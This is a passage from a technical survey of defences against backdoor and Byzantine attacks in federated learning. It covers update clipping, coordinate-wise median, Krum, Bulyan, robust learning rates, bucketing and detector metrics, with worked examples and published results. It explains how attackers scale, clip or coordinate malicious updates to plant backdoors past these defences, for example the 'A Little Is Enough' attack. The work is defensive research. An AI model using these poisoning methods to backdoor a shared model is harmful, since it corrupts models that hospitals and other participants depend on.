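Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but not over many rounds. In the ten-client example, suppose the backdoor appears once the model has moved a distance of 1 in a certain direction. Without clipping, the attacker can do this with one scaled update. With a bound of 1, the attacker moves the model 0.1 per round, and whether the backdoor appears depends on how much of that movement is undone by honest training.

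If honest clients undo a fifth of the accumulated movement in each round, the total levels off at 0.5, where the loss equals the attacker's gain of 0.1, and the backdoor never appears. If they undo only a hundredth, the total passes 1 in the eleventh round. Real training is less regular, but it also removes little of a backdoor on rare inputs.

Lycklama and colleagues tested clipping with a norm bound of 1.5 times the median. An attacker who took part in only one round failed on both common and rare inputs. An attacker who took part in every round had an ASR below 10% on common inputs such as green cars, but on rare inputs the ASR reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Adding a pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones. Clipping should therefore be weak against the artificial patches that most experiments use, provided the attacker can take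 part repeatedly.

Several attackers in the same round can also compensate for the norm limit on each client's update. On digits, the backdoor on common inputs almost never succeeded when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of each round's clients, but its ASR exceeded 50% at 26.7%. Data poisoning was fairly close to model poisoning in effectiveness in these tests, so clipping removed much of the advantage of controlling a client's training software.

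Lycklama and colleagues still consider clipping valuable for federated learning on phones. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part steadily, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. A malicious hospital in a small federation would not need to control nearly as many clients.

Results from small federations are correspondingly worse. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one malicious client among 20 on CIFAR-10. The client scaled every update to exactly the length the server allowed and reached an ASR of 90.5%, compared with 99.6% without a defence. They report that one such client was enough to plant the backdoor at any bound that still let the model learn properly. Their threat model lets the attacker see all honest updates, but this attack only requires knowing the bound.

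### Combining clipping with other defences

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a server should pair a defence against large deviations, such as clipping, with one that removes weak backdoors from the aggregated model. Other recent methods use clipping to make up for a weakness in another defence. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) filters out suspicious updates, then clips the rest to their median length because the filter cannot detect unusually long ones. *TrojanDam* (2025), which strengthens the model against backdoors in advance, needs clipping when attackers send very long updates. The combination held the ASR to 18.9% on CIFAR-10.

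Hu and colleagues use adaptive scaling to expose malicious updates instead of limiting them. After normalising the updates, the server raises the size of each entry to a power $\varphi$ and keeps its sign. With $\varphi = 2$, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is now nine times the smaller instead of three. The server chooses the power in each round from

$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD}$$

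where $D$ measures how much the updates' directions vary, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest power allowed, and $k$ controls how quickly the power falls as $D$ grows. When the updates look alike, the server magnifies small differences more strongly, in case an attacker is imitating honest clients. It then finds a central group of similar updates and averages those closest to it.

The full method had a lower ASR than an earlier one with a fixed power, but the adaptive power may not be the reason. In a test of the separate parts against the projected edge-case attack, the earlier method had an ASR of 6.0%. Adding only the adaptive power raised it to 8.2%, and then adding the central group reduced it to 4.4%. The paper's text gives 5.4% for the last figure, so these results are uncertain. The server also compares the updates only by direction and averages the accepted ones at their original length,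 so an attacker whose update passes the filter can still scale it up.

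## Robust aggregation rules

Clipping shortens long updates, but the server still averages them, so every malicious client can still influence every weight. Robust aggregation rules replace the average. The simplest rules treat each weight separately, while others compare whole updates with one another.

An example with one weight and five clients is enough to compare most robust aggregation rules. Suppose four honest clients send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and a malicious client sends 10. The plain average of all five is 2.84.

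### Median and trimmed mean

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each weight and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even. With the trimmed mean, it discards a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest. It has to trim at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, or an extreme value can survive. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

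In the example, the median is 1.1. Trimming one value at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is also 1.1. Both rules therefore remove nearly all of the attacker's influence.

Now suppose the attacker sends 1.3 instead of 10. The median and the trimmed mean are again 1.1, because the attacker's value is still the largest and its exact size doesn't affect them. The plain average is also 1.1, so the robust rules give no extra protection here. All three results are 0.05 above the honest average. An attacker who repeats this for 100 rounds moves the weight by 5, minus whatever honest training undoes.

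A small shift can also reverse the direction of a step. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest client's value, but the honest clients' average is +0.1.

### Geometric median

The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the updates, and squaring gives distant updates a strong pull. The geometric median minimises the sum of the plain distances instead:

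$$g(z) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

Here $w_k$ is client $k$'s model and $\alpha_k$ its share of the data. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) built RFA on this rule in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. The minimum has no direct formula, so the server approaches it in steps. It starts from some point $z$, gives each client the weight $\alpha_k / \max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)$, and takes the weighted average as the new $z$. The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero.

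In the example, the first step starts from 2.84 and gives the honest values relative weights between 0.52 and 0.61 and the attacker's value a weight of 0.14, which produces 1.58. The second step produces 1.21, and further steps approach the ordinary median, 1.1, which is also the geometric median when the values are single numbers. Pillutla and colleagues used three steps per round.

If malicious clients hold a share $\theta$ of the total weight, below one half, the exact geometric median is at most

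$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest model is. The factor is 3 when $\theta$ is 25% and 11 when it is 45%.

Each step of RFA is a weighted average, so the server can compute it under secure aggregation. In that case the clients calculate their own weights, and RFA's guarantee assumes that even malicious clients do so truthfully. Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA against corrupted data and updates designed to reverse the average, but not against backdoors. With corrupted data, RFA and plain averaging performed about equally well on neural networks.

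In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) proposed dividing the clients into groups, averaging within each group, and taking the geometric median of the group averages. Yin and colleagues point out that one malicious client in every group is enough to defeat this method.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

With Krum, the server picks one client's whole update and discards the rest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.

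A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends a distant value to shift the average, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest sum. If one attacker joins the four honest clients above and sends 100, a second can send 20.84, and the server will pick 20.84.

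Krum counts only near neighbours. Let $n$ be the number of updates in the round and $f$ the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. The server gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the result.

With five clients and $f = 1$, the server scores each value against its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05 and the attacker's 10 scores about 157. The server picks the value with the lowest score, breaking the tie between 1.0 and 1.1 by client number. If the attacker instead sends 1.15, that value has the lowest score, 0.005, and the server adopts it unchanged.

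Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more honest clients. With $m = 4$, the server leaves out the update of 10 and gets exactly 1.05. If the attacker sends 1.29 instead, that update scores 0.044, slightly lower than the score of the honest update of 0.9. The server then drops the honest update and gets 1.15, while a plain average would have given 1.10.

In experiments, the protection that Krum and Multi-Krum provide depends on the attack. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, made three of ten selected clients malicious on CIFAR-10. Simple scaled updates reached an attack success rate of 8% under Krum and 5% under Multi-Krum, but updates optimised so that the rule would select them reached about 100% under both.

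Dao and colleagues found that Krum failed against single-round attacks with scaled updates, and they attribute this to the malicious updates lying close to one another. That explanation works only if malicious updates make up about half of the round. With ten clients and $f = 3$, Krum scores each update by its distance to its five nearest neighbours, so each of three identical malicious updates would have three honest updates among its neighbours, all far away.

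In the four-client federation that *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes, the attack success rate was 94.9% under plain averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% under Krum. (The median and trimmed mean are identical here because trimming one value at each end leaves the middle two of four.) However, Krum's proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it does not cover even one attacker among four clients.

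### Bulyan

The distance between two updates with many weights is a poor measure of how much they differ in any single weight. Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest values for each typically lie 0.01 from their mean. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. An attacker can copy the honest average in every weight but one and change that one by 5, which is 500 times the normal spread. The resulting update is only about 11 from each honest update, so Krum would favour it because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

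El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, built an attack on this leeway and proposed Bulyan as a remedy. Bulyan has two stages. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update to a list, until the list holds $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it finds the median of the listed values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to it. As *FedGraM* (2025) writes the second stage,

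$$G[i] = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{X \in M[i]} X[i], \qquad \beta = n - 4f$$

where $M[i]$ contains the updates whose values for weight $i$ are closest to the median.

The second stage removes the single large change in the example. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ weights. However, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers, since it needs at least $4f + 3$ clients. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the list holds 27 updates, and the server averages only three values for each weight.

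### Reversing contested weights

The robust learning rate (RLR) targets backdoors directly. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, start from the idea that malicious and honest clients will disagree about the direction of at least some weights. For each weight $i$, the server adds up the signs of the clients' changes and sets its learning rate to

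$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then averages the updates as usual. Where too few clients agree, the negative rate moves the weight opposite to the average.

Suppose the threshold $\theta$ is 4, four honest clients send −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, and an attacker sends +1.0. The signs sum to 1, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the average of +0.18 and applies −0.18. But in the earlier example, all five clients sent positive values, so the signs sum to 5 and the server applies the full average of 2.84. RLR therefore also needs clipping to stop large updates that agree with honest ones in sign.

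Ozdayi and colleagues tested the robust learning rate (RLR) with 10% malicious clients who only poisoned their data. On IID clothing images, RLR reduced the attack success rate to 0%, from 100% under both plain averaging and the median, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, RLR reduced the attack success rate from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of an unattacked model, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%.

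RLR also slows training. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the server could start without it and switch it on near convergence to remove a backdoor already in the model. The threshold is hard to set. It should be more than the number of malicious clients in the round but no more than the number of honest ones. Honest clients with different data also send updates with different signs, so a high threshold reverses useful changes too.

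### Computing cost

The table compares how many operations the server needs to combine $n$ updates of $d$ weights each. Plain averaging takes about $nd$. The operation count for Krum comes from Blanchard and colleagues, and the other counts follow from the definitions of the rules.

| Rule | Malicious clients allowed for | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | $nd \log n$, to sort the values for each weight |
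| Trimmed mean | No more than the number trimmed at each end | $nd \log n$ |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Less than half of the total weight | $nd$ per step, usually three steps |
| Krum | $f < (n-2)/2$ | $n^2(d + \log n)$ |
| Multi-Krum | Fewer than half | Same as Krum if the server scores once, $m$ times as much if it repeats Krum |
| Bulyan with Krum | $f \le (n-3)/4$ | Up to $n - 2f$ runs of Krum, plus the second stage |
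| RLR | Fewer than the threshold $\theta$ | $nd$ |

Krum takes a lot of computation because the server compares every pair of updates. There are 1,225 pairs with 50 clients and 499,500 with 1,000. When Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, the server can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the distances between updates, which do not change between runs.

### What the theorems promise

Most of the theorems limit how far the server's result can be from the average of the honest updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient:

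$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

$F$ is the aggregation rule, $S$ is any set of $n - f$ updates that might be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the squared error to the spread of the honest updates.

Practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no such guarantee until Bareilles and colleagues proved one. For ten clients, one of them malicious, their formulas place Multi-Krum's coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 when $m = 9$, and Krum's between 0.8 and 6.6. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n - 2f)$, which is 0.125 here. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and it grows with the disagreement among honest clients.

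Yin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the final model. Suppose each of $n$ clients has $q$ examples from the same source, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For problems whose loss has a single, well-curved minimum, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each client has enough data. Adding clients reduces the second term, but the first stays the same as long as the malicious share does. For example, if a tenth of the clients send values above all the honest ones, the median moves from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest values, however many clients there are. For normally distributed values, this is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations in every round.

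These rates leave out the number of weights $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, or 1,000 times for a model with a million weights.

A neural network's loss has no single minimum, so Blanchard and colleagues prove only that training with Krum reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Their proof requires the true gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss changes fastest, to be longer than a certain multiple of the typical error in an honest client's estimate of it. The multiple depends on $n$ and $f$, and is about 4.8 for ten clients and one attacker. Near convergence the gradient shrinks while the clients' errors remain, so the guarantee no longer holds late in training,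 when a backdoor is most likely to last.

None of these results rules out a backdoor, since a backdoored model can also be close to the optimum on honest clients' data. The results bound the size of the error in each round but not its direction, so an attacker can use all of the permitted error to push the model towards the backdoor.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, base an attack on this allowance. They assume the honest values for each weight follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The malicious clients estimate both from models they train honestly on their own data, so they do not need to see anyone else's updates.

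The attackers then work out how far they can move from the mean and still control the median. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, they need two honest clients to lie beyond their value to form a majority of 26. About 4% of normally distributed values lie more than $1.75\sigma$ above the mean, so the attackers can send $\mu + 1.75\sigma$ and expect it to become the median. With fewer attackers the range is narrower, at about $0.6\sigma$ for 12 malicious clients among 51.

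To plant a backdoor, the attackers start from the estimated mean and train on triggered examples, penalizing movement away from the original weights. They then clip each weight to the range $\mu \pm z\sigma$, and every malicious client sends the same result. Baruch and colleagues used $z = 0.2$, well inside the limit.

Krum favours such an update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. An honest update differs from the mean $\mu$ by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights, so two honest updates are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A malicious update at $\mu + z\sigma$ is only about $\sigma\sqrt{(1 + z^2)d}$ from each honest one. With $z = 0.2$, these distances are $1.41\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and $1.02\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The attackers all send the same update, so the distance between their copies is zero, which lowers its score further. Bulyan starts with Krum, so all 12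 malicious updates can enter its list of 27, where they make up 44% of the updates, compared with 24% of those submitted.

In the experiments, all 51 clients had IID data and took part in every round, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image.

| Rule | Digits: ASR | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
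| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6%. The robust rules did worse than plain averaging because averaging dilutes the malicious updates with updates from 39 honest clients, while the other rules favour values near the centre, where the attackers place theirs. A server cannot just return to averaging, because a single scaled update would defeat it. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes on the digits, plain averaging also reached an attack success rate of 100%.

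The attack benefited from having nearly a quarter of the clients collude in every round, far more than anyone expects among phones. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered accuracy, which might reveal it to an operator who knew what accuracy to expect. However, the assumption of IID data made the attack harder, because $\sigma$ is larger when clients have different data, which makes malicious updates easier to hide.

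### Rounds with too many attackers

All these rules assume a limit on the number of malicious clients in a round, not in the whole federation. When the server draws a small sample at random, some rounds will contain far more attackers than average. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server selects ten clients. The chance that at least five are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.16\%$$

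Over 300 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is $1 - (1 - 0.0016)^{300}$, or about 39%. In such a round, the attackers can set the median to any value and so carry out a full model replacement. Five of ten clients are enough because the server averages the middle two values.

The other rules fail sooner. With ten clients, Krum's proof allows for at most three attackers. Each round has a 1.3% chance of containing four or more, so the chance of this happening at least once in 300 rounds is 98%. Bulyan allows for only one attacker among ten, and 26% of rounds contain at least two.

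Larger samples solve most of the problem. If the server selects 50 clients instead of ten, the chance that half of them are malicious falls to about one in a trillion per round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sufficient sample size for $T$ rounds and a success probability $p$:

$$\hat n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D(1/2,\, \alpha)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(1/2, \alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

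With 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, the server must select at least 26 per round to have a 99% probability of keeping an honest majority throughout 500 rounds. Tripling the number of rounds raises this minimum only to 29. Doubling the malicious share to 20% has a larger effect, raising the minimum given by the formula to 57. However, in an experiment on handwritten characters with that share, training failed only when the server selected fewer than 30 clients.

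The problem rarely arises if attackers control 0.1% of phones or fewer, and never in a small federation where every client takes part in every round. It matters most in experiments and deployments where about 10% of clients are malicious and each round samples about ten clients. In those settings, clipping updates before aggregation is a useful second safeguard, even against a malicious majority.

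## Why differences between honest clients limit robust aggregation

A server cannot tell from one unusual update alone whether the sender is an attacker or an honest client with unusual data. Suppose nine hospitals treat mostly adults and a tenth treats only children. The tenth hospital's honest update will differ from the rest, and a malicious hospital could send the same update. The server may lose the model's only data on children if it discards the update, or let an attack through if it keeps it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) used this ambiguity in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* to prove that no aggregation rule can fully protect training when honest clients' data differ.

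### Two federations that send the same updates

The proof compares two federations that look identical to the server. Suppose ten clients train a single weight $w$. Nine of them have the loss $w^2/2$, which is smallest at $w = 0$. The tenth behaves as if its loss were $w^2/2 - 10w$, which is smallest at $w = 10$.

In one federation, all ten clients are honest. Their average loss is $w^2/2 - w$, so the best weight is 1. In the other, the tenth client is malicious and only pretends to have the data that the tenth client has in the first, so the best weight for the honest clients is 0. The server receives the same updates in both federations, so it ends with the same weight in both. Its safest choice is 0.5, which gives an excess loss of 0.125 in either case, because any other weight does worse in one of the two.

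For the general result, let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Let $\mu$ be the minimum curvature of the losses. If $f$ of $n$ clients may be malicious, then for any training method there are losses that leave an excess of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n} \cdot G^2$$

The example has $G^2 = 10$, $f/n = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1$, which gives 0.125. (Karimireddy and colleagues print 4 instead of 8, but their loss functions give 8.)

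Longer training does not reduce this error, because further rounds do not help the server identify the honest clients. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into a part that shrinks with more training and a part that never vanishes, and proves lower bounds for both. Without a limit on how much honest clients differ, the second part could be arbitrarily large. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) therefore describes such limits as essential to any robustness guarantee.

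### The breakdown point

A fixed limit on the spread is often unrealistic, because honest clients' gradients may differ more when the model is far from a good solution. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one client's gradient is $w$ and another's is always 0. The spread is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed limit once $w$ is large enough.

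They use a more flexible condition, (G,B)-bounded heterogeneity. At every model, the spread of the honest gradients must be at most $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared length of the average honest gradient. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers the disagreement that grows with the average gradient. The two-client example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

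Under this condition, no method can guarantee any limit on the error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It is one half when $B^2 = 0$, one third when $B^2 = 1$ and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Below the breakdown point, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,(n - 2f - B^2 f)}$$

With two malicious clients among ten, this minimum is three times as large at $B^2 = 2$ as at $B^2 = 0$.

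A federation of four clients, one of them malicious, shows where the figure of one quarter comes from. One client's loss is smallest at $w = z$, and another's is equally steep but smallest at $w = 0$. The other two clients' losses do not depend on $w$, so their gradients are zero. Either of the clients with steep losses could be the attacker, so the best weight is either $z$ or 0, and the server cannot tell which from the other two updates. The three honest gradients satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 2$ however large $z$ is, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

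Allouah and colleagues also tested how many malicious clients training could withstand in practice. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their updates. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median, each after nearest-neighbour mixing, a preparatory step described below. All four failed when around a quarter of clients were malicious, far short of one half. The failure point is just above a quarter in the paper's main text and just below it in the appendix. With ten honest clients, the shares closest to a quarter are 3 of 13 (23%) and 4 of 14 (29%).

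Guarantees for actual aggregation rules can stop holding well below the breakdown point. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) proposes a rule with a better robustness coefficient than the earlier rules it compares. At $B^2 = 2$, the paper's convergence condition holds only if fewer than one seventh of the clients are malicious.

Large models can partly avoid the lower bound. If a network has enough weights to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the best model, so $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then converge without a lasting error if the malicious share is small compared with $1/B^2$.

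### Errors without an attacker

Robust aggregation rules can lower accuracy even when every client is honest. If five clients send +1 for a weight and four send −1, the average is 0.11 but the median is 1. The four clients have no effect on the result, although they are nearly half of the federation.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed the same effect with handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among clients, and made each digit about half as common as the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%. The test images were equally unbalanced, so a model could reach about 80% by recognising only the two or three most common digits.

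An attacker can exploit differences between honest clients without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. The server cannot reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the honest original. With five attackers among 25 clients and balanced data, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 37.3%, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging.

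### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both remedies average some updates together before the server applies a robust rule, so that the rule compares more similar inputs. With bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of $s$ and averages each group. This divides the spread between honest groups by $s$, but one malicious client is enough to contaminate a group.

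The table shows the accuracy of each rule on its own and with groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers, unbalanced digits | With bucketing | Mimic attack, balanced digits | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Bucketing helped every robust rule, but none of them did better than plain averaging in these tests.

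Grouping clients lowers the share of attackers a rule can tolerate. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can reduce a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and the server forms five pairs. The attackers land in three different pairs with probability 2/3, in which case they control three of the median's five inputs.

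In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) criticise this dependence on chance and propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which works without random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. They prove that this improves the robustness coefficient of Krum, the median and the geometric median from roughly a constant to the order of $f/n$, which is the best possible order for a fixed limit on the spread.

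In the example with five values of +1 and four of −1, if the server guards against one attacker, mixing replaces each +1 with the average of five +1s and three −1s, which is 0.25, and each −1 with 0. The median becomes 0.25, much closer to the true average of 0.11. If the server guards against three attackers, it averages only six neighbours, and the median is 0.67. Mixing therefore helps most when the server guards against few attackers.

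Neither remedy preserves the influence of a single unusual client. If nine clients send 0 and one sends 10, the median is still 0 after either pairing or mixing with $f = 1$. The lower bound shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the client that sent 10 could be an attacker.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani measured this loss in 54,214 training runs on medical data from real institutions (*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, 2026). The study covered heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. For each rule, Malkani calculated each client's influence on the combined update relative to its nominal share.

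The table shows results for the median with equally weighted clients. Every client was honest, but the server guarded against one attacker. The heart disease score is accuracy, the breast cancer score is the percentage of patient pairs ranked in the right order of survival, and the skin lesion score is accuracy averaged over lesion types.

| Data | Client with least influence | Its share of the data | Its relative influence | Score: plain average | Score: median |
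|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6.2% | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Breast cancer | South | 18.0% | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0 | 53.4% | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 |

The median, trimmed mean and geometric median gave less influence to clients whose updates were far from the rest, whether those clients were small or large. On heart disease, the most distant updates came from the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. On skin lesions, large centres tended to send more distant updates, so the rules discounted more than half of the data. The smallest centre's own accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

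Losing influence did not always lower accuracy. On heart disease, the median performed better than plain averaging, even for the worst-served hospital. Krum, which keeps only one update per round, did much worse on the other two data sets. On breast cancer, it chose the update from Canada, which had 40 training patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen every client equally often, and the score fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

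Weighting clients by the size of their data sets can shift the loss to small hospitals. On the heart disease data, the weighted median gave the Swiss client no influence. On the skin lesion data, Centre 0 had more than half of the total weight, so the weighted median copied its update. Accuracy at Centre 1 was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. When Centre 0 attacked, the model was little better than random guessing.

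Even perfect detection of an attacker would not recover the data it could have contributed honestly. Malkani measured this loss by training without Centre 0, which lowered the unweighted median's performance by 7.5 points. Centre 0's attacks lowered it by a further 3.8 points on average. If a robustness test reported only the total, readers would blame the aggregation rule for both losses.

Bucketing is of little use in federations this small, because four hospitals form only two pairs and one attacker contaminates half of them. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point, lowered scores the least of any rule when there was no attack. With equal weights, it scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on breast cancer and skin lesions, and 2.5 points higher on heart disease.

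### What applies to backdoors

A backdoor update can look like one from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose a clinic draws an ink mark beside suspicious skin lesions before photographing them. When the clinic trains honestly on these photographs, the model learns to associate ink with cancer. An attacker who wants ink to trigger a false diagnosis can send the same update, so a server that accepts the clinic's update must also accept the attacker's.

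This argument covers only updates that an honest client could plausibly send, which excludes a model-replacement update 100 times the normal length. It also assumes the server has no other information. A trusted set of test images, or knowledge of how each clinic takes its photographs, could reveal the problem.

The numerical limits do not apply to backdoors, because they concern the average loss on honest clients' data, which a backdoor does not have to raise. Karimireddy and colleagues study overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors as an open problem. Malkani's attacks were also untargeted.

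Backdoors can succeed even when the fraction of malicious clients is below the breakdown point. Baruch and colleagues planted one with 24% malicious clients on IID data, where the breakdown point is close to one half. Fenaux and colleagues needed only one malicious client in 20 to defeat clipping. The lower bound also does not prove that a backdoor must succeed, because the unavoidable error may be unrelated to any trigger.

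The exception for large models does not protect against backdoors either. A network with enough weights to fit every honest client's data may also be able to fit the attacker's triggered examples. The honest gradients can then all be zero while the backdoor is in place, so further honest training would not remove it.

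## Detecting and clustering suspicious updates

A detector examines the updates in a round and decides which ones the server should discard or count for less. Honest clients can also have unusual data, so the designer of a detector has to make a further assumption about how malicious clients behave. Their updates might resemble one another, differ from the majority's, disagree with a trusted reference, or change oddly from round to round. An attacker who can plant the backdoor without behaving as assumed escapes detection.

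### Precision, recall and false positives

Detectors make two kinds of mistake: they flag honest updates and miss malicious ones. Let $TP$ be the number of malicious updates flagged, $FP$ the honest updates flagged, $FN$ the malicious updates missed and $TN$ the honest updates accepted. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

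If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the server flags 9, including all 4 attackers, recall is 100% and precision is 44%. The false-positive rate is 31%, because 5 of the 16 honest clients were flagged.

Precision also depends on how rare attackers are. If one of 1,000 selected phones is malicious and the false-positive rate is 5%, the server flags about 50 honest phones to catch one attacker, so precision is 2%. In a round with no attacker, every flag is a mistake. A server that always splits the updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one will then discard honest updates, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg*.

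Discarding honest updates slows training and removes data that the model may need. It also gives any malicious update that the server misses a larger share of the average. With ten honest and two malicious clients, the attackers supply 17% of the average. If the server wrongly drops five honest clients, the attackers' share rises to 29%.

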